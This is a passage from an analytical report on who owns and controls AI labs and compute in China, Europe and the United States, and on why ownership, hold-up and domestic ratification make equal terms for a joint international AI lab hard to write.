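Stock market investors have made some of these labs expensive to buy. In mid-June 2026, Zhipu's market value was $95 billion and MiniMax's was $17.7 billion, according to Jiang. A buyer would have had to offer Zhipu's shareholders more than DeepSeek was worth even after its second funding round. A Hong Kong listing also gives minority shareholders takeover protections that DeepSeek's passive partners lack.

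### Does it matter that the state is an investor?

The state could matter more than its shares suggest if its money decided which labs succeed. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) compares the investments of Chinese government funds and private venture capital funds between 2000 and 2023. The government funds invested about $184 billion in nearly 10,000 AI companies.

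Government funds spread their money over more of the country than private funds did, and chose companies that looked weaker at the time. But those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private funds also tended to follow government funds into a company, particularly when the company looked weak and its home-town government had invested in it directly.

One explanation is that local officials know things about local companies that distant investors do not. Another is that a company with a government shareholder finds it easier to win public contracts, so the investment itself causes the growth. A third is that weak companies have more room to improve. The comparison cannot fully separate these explanations, because the funds did not choose companies at random.

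DeepSeek's history looks quite different. It became famous without the state as a shareholder, and most of the state-linked money came in the second round, after Tencent and CATL had invested.

*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) examines whether private investment firms in China want the state's money. The researchers ran a field experiment with a company that serves the industry. Fund managers rated profiles of possible investors, and the researchers randomly varied the features of each profile, including its ties to government. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the organisers would use the ratings to introduce them to real investors. The participants, both managers and investors, handled nearly $1 trillion in total.

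The average private firm preferred investors without government ties. The best-performing firms disliked such ties most, while government-owned firms did not mind them. Further surveys suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions. Because the researchers assigned the ties at random, differences in wealth or reputation between real state and private investors cannot explain the result.

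A lab that needs tens of billions of yuan has fewer possible funders than an investment firm. Still, Liang's terms are what one would expect from a founder who shared those managers' worry and had the bargaining power to act on it. He took 28.7 billion yuan from state-linked investors in the second round and gave voting rights to only one of them, which holds a tiny stake. StepFun and Zhipu, which had less to bargain with, may have had to accept more conditions.

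### What shareholder lists leave out

The 5% estimate for DeepSeek counts each investor as either state or private, though most are a mix of the two. For example, the table counts CITIC Securities' whole stake in DeepSeek as the state's, but CITIC Securities is a listed company, and the state-owned CITIC group holds only about a fifth of its shares. Counting only the profits that would eventually reach the state would put the total well below 5%.

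Counting private funds as wholly private can also understate the state's share. According to 杨, Monolith, a private investment firm, put 7.5 billion yuan into the second round through a fund whose investors include Zijin Mining. Zijin's largest shareholder is an investment company that belongs to a county government in Fujian, so a little public money came in through a private firm. Private investment funds supplied about 36% of the money in the second-round partnership, which gives them roughly 6% of DeepSeek. If half of their money came from the state, the state's share of DeepSeek would rise from 5% to 8%. If all of it did, the share would reach about 11%, and Liang would still cast the votes.

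Shareholder lists do not show control by contract either. The travel company Ctrip controls one of DeepSeek's second-round investors only through contracts. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance use such contracts on a much larger scale, because China limits foreign ownership of internet businesses. Their foreign shareholders own shares in a Cayman Islands company that controls key Chinese businesses by contract without owning them. If the group wanted to transfer a Chinese AI unit, those shareholders might have to approve the transfer, or might only be able to demand compensation afterwards. That would depend on which company in the group owns the unit and on how a Chinese court read the contracts.

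The register also omits private agreements between shareholders. The national AI fund might have a veto over a sale of DeepSeek, or the right to appoint a director, and the register would not necessarily show it. It doesn't cover public grants, cheap loans and subsidised computing power, which a lab can come to depend on without selling any shares, or the influence officials have through golden shares and party committees.

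DeepSeek would have to answer some of these questions if it listed on the stock market. Liang has hired CITIC Securities, now also one of his largest state-linked investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai. Liu cited market reports that DeepSeek plans to submit a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. In the prospectus, DeepSeek would have to name its main shareholders and explain who controls the company, including any special rights that survive the listing.

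## What could Europe put into a joint project?

Europe could contribute publicly funded supercomputers, a few private AI developers and perhaps some influence over ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. Governments own many of the supercomputers but very little of the companies. The United States and China have leading labs, but their governments would need to obtain them from private owners.

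### Public compute

Public compute means computing facilities that governments fund or own and offer to researchers and firms. The EU's main buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers jointly with European countries. Its programmes are at very different stages.

| Programme | Position in late 2026 | Who pays | Who owns the machines | Who gets machine time |
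|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | 19 chosen; some running, others under construction | EU up to half, host countries most of the rest | EuroHPC, at least for the first five years | Researchers, public bodies and firms, mostly free |
| AI gigafactories, first phase | Bidding open; €1 billion of EU money firm | EU up to 17% of computing equipment, states at least as much, consortia the rest | The consortia | The consortia's customers, plus a share for public buyers |
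| AI gigafactories, second phase | Dependent on the next EU budget | Same split, with up to €4 billion more from the EU | The consortia | Same as in the first phase |
| InvestAI | A target of €200 billion, announced in 2025 | Mostly private investors | Whoever invests | No general rule |

#### AI Factories

An AI Factory is a supercomputer suited to AI, together with staff who help companies and scientists use it. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the machine. According to a European Parliament summary, EuroHPC owns the machine but can transfer it to its host organisation after five years.

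The largest EuroHPC supercomputer is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany. It has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing AI computers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and that EuroHPC expects a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, in 2027. The ranking overstates Europe's position, because most American AI companies don't enter their clusters. Several of the other AI Factories are still waiting for their machines. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in November that some were still under construction.

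The EU and the host country divide a supercomputer's time roughly in proportion to what each paid for it. Up to 30% of EuroHPC's share goes to companies developing AI, and small firms pay nothing, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025). If the EU paid for half of a machine, these companies would get at most 15% of its time this way.

The allocations are small for a frontier lab. A start-up can get up to 50,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) over three months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. JUPITER's chips, all running together, would use that up in about two hours. Larger allocations exist, but they last a year at most. A joint lab would want most of a machine for months, so the governments would have to turn away many of the scientists and start-ups they built it for.

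#### The gigafactories

The EU plans up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models. Four would open with 25,000 H100-equivalents each and grow to at least 75,000, while the other three would open with 40,000 each and grow to at least 100,000. EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion.

Suppose one of the larger sites needs computing equipment worth €3 billion. The EU would pay up to 17%, or €510 million, and the host country would have to match that. If each paid €510 million, the consortium that built the site would need to find the remaining €1.98 billion and also pay for the buildings, staff and electricity.

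The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) would have allowed the EU to own part of the equipment. But under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), public authorities will instead buy machine time over five years, and payments will start only when a site is ready. The EU will therefore own none of the chips. A national government could still own some as a member of a consortium. Spain's bid, for example, includes the Spanish and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

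Governments will have some control without ownership. A public body, made up of the Commission and the states that pay for a site, must approve any change in the site's ultimate ownership and any move of critical assets outside the EU. It must also approve any agreement to give foreign organisations access that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy. It could therefore keep a joint project with Washington or Beijing out of a gigafactory, but it could not give such a project the consortium's machine time, which banks and telephone companies had paid for.

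Most of the money is still uncertain. The Commission advertises up to €10 billion of public money and hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reported. But the firm commitment covers only the first phase, with €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from the states. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which politicians have yet to settle.

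The timetable has slipped too. On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave 3 December 2026 as the deadline for bids for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones. El Derecho has since reported another extension for the larger sites, to 30 December. Virkkunen, speaking before that extension, called the delay regrettable but said member states had asked for more time to arrange funding, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She hopes projects can start within a year. The winners then have up to 18 months to get ready, so the first sites may not open until 2028 or 2029.

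Some possible bidders doubt they will find enough customers. Fakti.bg's second-hand report *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites industry experts who said that very few companies wanted to rent computing power to train their own models. That worries investors, but it might help a joint project, which could become a large customer for a half-empty site.

#### InvestAI

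The Commission first announced the gigafactories in February 2025, as part of its InvestAI initiative. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said InvestAI would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Private companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion of the total and meant to put it into projects of their own choosing, so the €200 billion is not a sum Europe could bring to a negotiation.

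### How large is Europe's public compute?

In mid-2025, xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis had about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 newer ones. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same processing speed, so the 200,000 chips count as roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than eight times JUPITER's total, even without the newer chips.

The gigafactories would narrow the gap slowly. At their minimum sizes, all seven together would open with:

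(4 × 25,000) + (3 × 40,000) = 220,000 H100-equivalents

Around 2028 or 2029, Europe's entire gigafactory programme might have about as much computing power as one American company, xAI, had at one site in 2025. The second phase would raise the minimum to 600,000, but xAI has already built a larger site near the first, and its competitors are building their own.

The chips would also be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the consortia can get hardware. If Europe offered its gigafactories to a project that included China, the US government could object under its export controls, even though the buildings were in Spain or Poland.

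### What does a supercomputer lack?

JUPITER could still train a large model. An H100-class chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on paper, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The whole machine would then manage:

24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10¹⁹ operations per second

Belfield's figure for training GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At JUPITER's speed, that would take a little over three weeks if nobody else used the machine. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the leading labs now train much larger models.

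Computing power is also the part of a lab that money can most easily replace. Anthropic rents some of its capacity from SpaceX and remains a frontier lab. A computing centre that wanted to become a frontier lab would find it much harder to rent the rest:

- It has engineers who keep the machine running, but few who have trained a frontier model.
- It lacks the labs' unpublished methods for choosing data, avoiding failed runs and improving a model after its main training.
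- It has no existing model from which to start.
- It has few paying customers, whose use of a model brings in money and shows where the model fails.

Even Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, has preferred to build its own facilities. Króliński and Lemke (2026) report in *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* that it borrowed $830 million for data centres. They interviewed five Polish start-ups, a computing centre and industry bodies, and found real demand for public compute among firms that apply AI in areas such as health care and defence. But they argue that companies building frontier language models need larger and more specialised machines, which are often private.

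The EU has one legal route from public compute towards a public model. Under the 2026 regulation, EuroHPC can hold a competition to give free machine time to European projects that develop open frontier models. These projects must make their models widely available to European researchers, businesses and public authorities. This requirement would suit a scientific project, but not Hausenloy and colleagues' highly secure facility or a joint lab that wanted to keep its models from third countries.

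### Who owns Europe's AI companies?

Mistral would bring much of what the computing centres lack. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in 2023, and it sells its models to European businesses and governments. Its models have generally trailed the best American and Chinese ones, so Mistral would contribute less than OpenAI or DeepSeek.

ASML became Mistral's largest outside shareholder in September 2025, when it invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. The deal valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, including the new money. Other investors include Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, as well as Nvidia and the American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Later share sales may have changed the percentages, but Bpifrance has only a small stake and the founders still run the company. France therefore could not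 contribute Mistral as state property, and a project that bought it would pay part of the price to American investors.

Germany's two best-known AI developers would add less. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, once hoped to compete with OpenAI, but in 2024 it turned to helping companies and governments use AI. By 2025 its most important backer was the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, is among the leading developers of image-generating models but does not make general-purpose ones. It raised $300 million in December 2025, at a valuation of $3.25 billion, from investors including the American companies Salesforce and Nvidia.

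#### Britain

Europe's strongest AI lab, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Much of its staff is in Britain, but Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. If Alphabet agreed to put the lab into a joint project, Washington would probably count it as an American contribution, and Britain could hardly claim it as well. Britain could, however, ask for something in return for letting the work continue in London or for helping the lab's researchers to move.

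Britain also has public compute. Its largest AI machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, uses the same type of chip as JUPITER but has less than a quarter as many (5,448). The government paid for it, and researchers can apply to use it for free.

Britain is outside the EU, so Brussels couldn't include Isambard-AI in an offer. British applicants can use the EU's share of its older supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. But Britain cannot host a gigafactory, because each one must be in an EU member state.

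### Is ASML the real bargaining asset?

Europe's best asset is perhaps the Dutch company ASML, the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel use them too. A joint project could rent data centres in many countries and hire engineers from many labs, but every new generation of chips it bought would depend on ASML. This gives Europe a reason to ask for a large role despite its small computing clusters. Some proposals would give founding seats to countries that supply the chip industry.

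Europe's governments don't own ASML. Its shares trade in Amsterdam and New York, large investment funds own many of them, and the Dutch state owns none. A foundation can also acquire special shares to protect the company from a hostile takeover. The EU therefore could not put ASML into a joint project, just as the US government could not put in Nvidia.

The Dutch government can block ASML's exports. It has never allowed the company to ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required export licences for some less advanced machines. But it cannot use a licence to make ASML build a machine, lower its price or give a joint project priority over TSMC.

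Refusing exports would also take effect slowly and hurt Europe itself. TSMC already has many EUV machines, which would keep working until they ran short of parts and maintenance. ASML would lose sales, and European companies would eventually run short of chips along with everyone else. Washington could retaliate, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego and American export rules cover some of its technology.

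Europe might gain more by offering exports than by refusing them. China badly wants EUV machines, and permission to buy them could be worth more to Beijing than time on JUPITER. But this offer, the most attractive to China, would be the hardest for the United States to accept, because Washington has spent years pressing the Dutch to keep the machines out of China. If the joint project supplied China with finished chips instead, Beijing would need the machines less, which would weaken Europe's offer.

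## Why do different owners make equal terms hard to write?

Any two rivals would struggle to write equal terms for a joint AI project, but different ownership adds four difficulties. The same promise can require each party to give up something different, and equal votes can give the parties unequal influence. Owners can reopen the deal after everyone has signed it. Private shareholders also want profits from a project that governments want for other reasons.

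### The same promise has different costs

A treaty clause such as "each side transfers one lab" would require something different of each side. The US government would have to persuade Anthropic's founders and its trust, then find about $1.1 trillion for the shareholders. Beijing would have to deal mainly with Liang Wenfeng, who controls DeepSeek, and could buy him out or override him. Europe's governments have no frontier lab to transfer, so they would probably offer a supercomputer and turn away the scientists who use it.

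One government would therefore spend money, another might have to frighten the founders of other companies in its country, and the third would withdraw a public service. Negotiators have no common unit for comparing these burdens.

Money doesn't work well as a measure of equal contributions. Suppose each side had to contribute assets worth $100 billion. A Bloomberg calculation in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) values DeepSeek at $86 billion, so China would have to hand over the whole company and a little more. The United States could hand over about 9% of Anthropic, which would give the project neither control of the lab nor access to its models. If each side contributed a whole lab instead, Anthropic would be worth almost thirteen times as much as DeepSeek.

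These values also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. In April 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $10 billion for DeepSeek, and by June it was above $50 billion, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026) reported. A price that seemed fair when talks opened could be badly out of date before anyone signed. Values can also fall. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, the American stock market entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak.

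The US government might build its own lab instead of buying one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists this as one possible form of an American national project, alongside nationalisation and a public-private partnership. But it leaves open how any such project would bring in other labs, whether American or foreign.

### Votes that are equal only on paper

Imagine the project has a six-seat board. The United States, China and Europe each get one seat for their government and one for a company, and a motion needs four votes to pass. The three parties have equal votes, but suppose China's two members always vote together, while the other four decide independently.

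The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often a voter could change the result. The first step is to count, for each voter, the ways the others could vote that would leave this voter to decide whether the motion passes. A voter's index is that count divided by the sum of all the voters' counts.

China's members act as a single voter with two votes. The other four can vote in 16 ways, and China decides the result in 10 of them:

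- Exactly two of the four vote yes, which can happen in 6 ways.
- Exactly three of the four vote yes, which can happen in 4 ways.

With fewer than two yes votes from the others, the motion fails whatever China does. With four, it passes anyway.

The US government has one vote, so it decides the result only when the others cast exactly three yes votes. This happens in 4 cases: three where China and only one of the other three members vote yes, and one where China votes no and the other three all vote yes. The American company and the two European members also get 4 each. Adding China's 10 gives a total of 10 + (4 × 4) = 26.

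China: 10 ÷ 26 ≈ 38%

United States: (4 + 4) ÷ 26 ≈ 31%

Europe: (4 + 4) ÷ 26 ≈ 31%

The gap is modest, and the index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of a real board. But adding the two American seats together overstates Washington's power. If the American company votes independently, Washington controls only its own seat and has 15% of the power. Beijing would have 38% if it directed both Chinese votes.

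The difference disappears if every pair votes together. The board then has three voters with two votes each, and any two of them can pass a motion. Each voter decides the result when exactly one of the others votes yes. This can happen in 2 ways, so each voter has 2 of the 6 deciding cases, or a third.

China's advantage also disappears if the American and Chinese pairs each vote as a bloc and the European pair does not. Each bloc then decides the result in 4 cases and each European member in 2, so every party again has a third of the total. China therefore has an advantage only if its own pair coordinates and neither of the other pairs does.

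An American company and its government could agree on some questions but probably not on all. Both would want to stop espionage, for example. They would be more likely to disagree about when to release a model, since the company earns nothing from a model that the government holds back.

It is also far from certain that China's pair would always vote together. Beijing's shares carry almost no votes, so it would have to rely on something else if it told Liang how to vote. Of the four difficulties, this one is the least connected to ownership.

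### What the contract leaves open

Ownership still matters after the parties sign, because no contract can cover everything that might happen. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on this fact.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives a simple example. A publisher orders copies of a book from a printer and later wants more. If the contract doesn't mention another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one. The owner has the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

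*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when a contract leaves something out. A power company builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract with the mine's owner. Ten years later, ash in the coal turns out to be hurting the plant's profits, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner can charge a lot to switch to cleaner coal, because the plant can't get coal cheaply from anywhere else. Economists call this hold-up. A careful power company would foresee it and might build farther away, between several mines, even though transport would cost more.

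The same thing could happen in a joint lab:

1. The United States and China agree that the lab will use a data centre belonging to an American cloud company, with a fixed number of today's chips.

2. DeepSeek's engineers adapt their methods to those chips. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's V4 model runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so this would take a good deal of work, much of it useless outside the joint lab.

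3. Two years later a much better chip comes out. The agreement doesn't say whether the lab must get it.

4. The cloud company offers to install the new chips for a much higher fee. Or Washington refuses an export licence until China gives up some of its votes.

5. The Chinese side has let its work on Huawei chips lapse, so it has to accept.

Chinese negotiators would probably foresee the last step before they signed, and keep some of their best engineers at home working on Huawei chips. American negotiators might hold back their labs' best training methods, because those methods couldn't be taken back once shared. Goldstein and Salib's plan depends on the joint lab being the best in the world, which it wouldn't be if both countries held back enough.

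#### Why an extra owner makes hold-up worse

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) shows how needing another owner's agreement can discourage investment. In its example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a style of cooking that is worth 240 to one customer. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him, expects half of the 240, or 120, and learns the style. If the skipper owns it, the chef needs an agreement with both the skipper and the customer. He then expects a third, or 80, which is less than the training costs, so he doesn't learn the style.

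The numbers are invented, and real bargainers don't always split things equally. But DeepSeek's engineers would be in much the same position as the chef. They would have to satisfy one American party if the US government owned the data centre, but two if a cloud company owned it. American engineers who needed the consent of both Beijing and a Chinese founder would have the same problem.

Hart and Moore also conclude that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. This is awkward for a joint lab, because rivals on equal terms would almost certainly both want a veto. Hart and Moore allow that joint ownership may work better when people build a physical asset together to sell it, since anyone without a share would have little reason to help. A finished model is perhaps an easier case still, because each country can keep a copy and neither can then deny the other access, but data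 centres and researchers cannot be copied.

#### Staff and seizure

Researchers can demand better terms from a project even if it owns everything else. Hart points out that buying a coal mine would achieve little if its manager were irreplaceable, because the manager could still demand a huge pay rise.

*DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (ciw.news newsletter, 2026) argues that DeepSeek sought outside money mainly because researchers were leaving for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. An agreed share price would let it offer staff share options of known value. Keeping staff may be only part of the reason, since *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* (Mint) reports that DeepSeek planned to spend the money on research and computing infrastructure. Still, Liang's almost complete control of the company did not stop researchers from leaving.

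The theory fits governments less well than companies. Grossman and Hart define ownership as all the rights over an asset that the owner hasn't given away and that nobody, including the government, has taken by force. Courts can usually protect a mine's owner from a power company, but they offer much less protection from the state where the mine is. A data centre's location might therefore matter more than who owns it, especially in a crisis.

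In theory, a contract could also avoid hold-up. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that it could make people tell the truth about their costs. One party would state its cost, the other could challenge the figure, and large fines paid to a third party would make lying or a false challenge expensive. The parties could then agree on fair prices later without relying on ownership. Hart replies that he knows of no real contract that works like this. The United States and China would also have to agree on who should collect the fines.

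### Profits for shareholders, benefits for states

The US government might try to save money by giving Anthropic's shareholders a stake in the joint project instead of cash. Suppose DeepSeek's shareholders got the same offer, and the project then made a profit of $20 billion a year.

If the two countries split the profit equally, each group of shareholders would get $10 billion. That is a return of about 12% on DeepSeek's value of $86 billion, but only 0.9% on Anthropic's $1.1 trillion. If they split it in proportion to the labs' values, both groups would earn the same return, but about 93% of the money would go to the American side. A split can give the countries equal amounts and the shareholders equal returns only if the labs are worth the same.

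The project would also have to set prices. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input text and 35 times cheaper for output text. A government that wanted its hospitals and small businesses to use AI would like DeepSeek's prices, but shareholders who had given up part of an American lab would want higher ones. Charging different prices in each country would be difficult, because the versions would come from the same base model and many customers would try to buy the cheaper one.

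Liang has told investors that DeepSeek will keep developing open-source models and puts basic research ahead of short-term profit. Mint reported that some of his investors have pressed for more ways to charge users. So DeepSeek would bring a disagreement about profit into the joint lab even if its American partner had no shareholders.

Profit could affect safety as well. Hart describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons. Government contracts with these prisons are long and detailed but cannot fully specify how guards use force or the quality of the guards, so a company can save money by hiring unqualified ones. A government that runs its own prison can forbid this, although its managers have less reason to look for better ways of working. The three economists thought the case for private management was weak in maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence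 matters most.

A joint lab might have the same trouble with safety testing and with protecting its models from theft. Both are hard to specify in advance, and a private owner could save money by doing less of either. Competition sometimes discourages poor quality, but the joint lab is supposed to have no equal competitors. Public owners can also skimp on both, especially when budgets are tight.

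### Is ownership the real obstacle?

DeepSeek's voting arrangements are much more like Meta's than a state-owned company's, so the problem is not simply one of private American labs against state-owned Chinese ones. The ciw.news newsletter tells businesses that they are really dealing with "Liang and Beijing", which is right only if Beijing can put pressure on Liang without controlling the votes. Much of the difference between what DeepSeek and Meta would cost to buy comes from their market values, and most of the rest would depend on how each government treated an owner who refused to sell.

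#### Unequal capability

Even if American and Chinese labs had the same kind of owners, the United States would bring far more to a joint project than China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal for cooperation among smaller powers, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. It projected that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with nearly $100 billion in China.

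The labs are just as unequal in funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. DeepSeek has raised about $22 billion in its two rounds, including Liang's own money. Given that gap, an American negotiator would surely ask why China should get half the votes and half the computing power.

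Ownership probably explains some of this gap, because private investors have supplied most of the American labs' money. But it does not explain all of it, since nationalising DeepSeek would not give China more chips.

#### Distrust

DeepSeek's history is a rough test of whether ownership causes the distrust. It had no reported state shareholder before June 2026, yet American export controls had already limited its access to advanced chips. According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, Washington used these controls to try to widen its lead over China, and DeepSeek's researchers responded by getting more out of the chips they had. Washington was worried about Chinese AI in general and would have had much the same worry if Liang had owned every share.

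Goldstein and Salib's main concern, that one country might secretly build a better model, doesn't depend on who owns the labs. Two governments that owned their labs would have the same reason to suspect each other. Private ownership adds one complication, since a company might not tell its own government that it had built a better model.

Belfield's allied partnership gives some idea of what happens when the parties trust each other more. He models it on the F-35 programme, which has one private company as its lead contractor and other private companies from several countries as subcontractors. The programme shows that governments and private owners can build something very complicated together. But it is poor evidence that they can do so as equals, because the United States leads it, which settles many of the questions that a contract leaves open.

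Even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, Washington would have to pay Anthropic's shareholders, and the project would have to divide its profits. Those two problems would mostly disappear if both countries owned their labs outright. Hold-up would remain, because each government would still control machines and people that the other needed. Each would also still worry that the other had a secret model.

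## Could Washington deliver labs it does not own?

Washington could probably keep a promise to hold American labs back, for example by delaying a new model. A promise to put a lab into a joint project would be much harder to keep, because founders, suppliers and researchers could all refuse to cooperate after the government signed.

### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the best-known account of this problem in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He describes a national leader as playing at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, government agencies and interest groups at home. A move that makes sense at one table may be a disaster at the other. After negotiators reach a tentative deal abroad, the people at home can accept or reject it, but they can't change its terms without reopening the talks.

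Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, whether or not it involves a vote. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's trade unions refuse to accept it, he counts that as failed ratification. A joint AI lab could fail in the same way if Congress approved it and the researchers then resigned.

A win-set is all the international deals that a negotiator's domestic constituents would accept. Two governments can agree only on a deal in both their win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Constituents who would lose little if talks failed will accept fewer deals. The owners of OpenAI and Anthropic are doing very well without a joint project, so they would probably reject most of the terms a negotiator could obtain. A serious accident, or the threat of much heavier regulation, might change their minds.

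Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which domestic actors block the deal. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing some imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to ratify the change. The two kinds of defection can be hard to tell apart from abroad. If Anthropic's founders turned down a joint lab, Beijing might suspect that the White House had encouraged them.

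Putnam's main example is the successful Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from government control. Carter told reporters that "each of us has been careful not to promise more than he can deliver". The three governments kept nearly all of these promises, although opponents in Congress had blocked the change in oil prices for years. Putnam concludes that the deal worked because a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to win the argument at home. A president who had promised Beijing an American lab would need similar allies, ideally including some inside the lab.

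### A deal that fails at home

Suppose Washington and Beijing negotiate over one number, the American share of control in a joint lab, and China gets the rest. The positions are:

- Washington accepts 40% or more.
- Beijing accepts an American share of up to 50%.
- The American labs and their investors insist on at least 55%.

The governments can agree on anything from 40% to 50%, but the labs would reject every deal in that range, and Beijing would reject any deal the labs would accept. If Washington signed at 50% and hoped to persuade the labs later, it would probably end up breaking the agreement because it could not get them to comply, which is known as involuntary defection.

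A side payment, an extra benefit for someone who would otherwise say no, could close the gap. For example, Washington could pay the labs' owners $10 billion (an invented price) for each percentage point of control they gave up.

| Payment to the labs' owners | Lowest American share they accept | Deals that everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | None |
| $50 billion | 50% | 50% only |
| $100 billion | 45% | 45% to 50% |
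| $150 billion | 40% | 40% to 50% |

Paying $40 billion would achieve nothing, because the owners would still want 51%. Paying more than $150 billion would be wasteful, because Washington itself won't accept less than 40%.

Congress controls federal spending, so if Washington paid the labs, Congress could also reject the deal. Washington could instead offer Beijing something, such as permission to buy better chips, in return for Beijing's acceptance of a 55% American share. That would cost the Treasury nothing, but the deal might lose votes in Congress.

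Putnam argues that the value of a side payment depends on how much it raises the chances of ratification, not on its size. Carter's White House, for example, offered public works projects to help win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal Treaty. At Anthropic, cash could satisfy every ordinary shareholder and still not win over the founders or the trust. The example also assumes that founders would sell control at some price, but some might refuse any offer.

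### Do tied hands help a negotiator?

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a negotiator can gain from being unable to make concessions. If the labs in the example insisted on 48% instead of 55%, Washington could truthfully tell Beijing that nothing lower would survive at home. The possible deals would then shrink from 40–50% to 48–50%, which would favor the United States. But because the labs insist on 55%, which is above the original range, no deal is possible.

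American negotiators have often used this argument. During the Panama Canal talks, the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

It works less well when the other side doubts that the negotiator can deliver anything. Say the joint lab would be worth $100 billion to Beijing if the American labs joined, but would cost it $50 billion if they pulled out after China had contributed its researchers and methods. If Beijing saw a 60% chance that they would join, the average value of the deal, in billions of dollars, would be:

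(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 50) = 40

That is $60 billion less than a guaranteed deal would be worth, and Putnam expects a government in this position to ask for more in return. If Beijing thought the chance was below one in three, it would do better to refuse. It would also have reason to exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer.

Later research supports Schelling's conjecture only in part. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) mathematically models negotiations in which both sides face limits at home. If one negotiator faces tight limits and the other faces loose or moderate ones, the first gets a better deal than if neither faced limits. But when the negotiators lack full information, the opposite can happen. The AI labs' situation looks more like this second case, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what its founders would accept.

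In another model, by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys, a negotiator gains from division at home on questions where the two governments disagree, and from unity at home where they agree. A split among its labs might therefore help Washington more in bargaining over voting shares than in bargaining over preventing accidents, which both governments want.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models how an upcoming election affects a leader's bargaining with another country. After an election, hawks have more leverage than doves because they can credibly threaten to walk away. But if voters choose the candidate they expect to bargain better in future, hawks may reject deals before the election that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, they accept worse deals than doves would.

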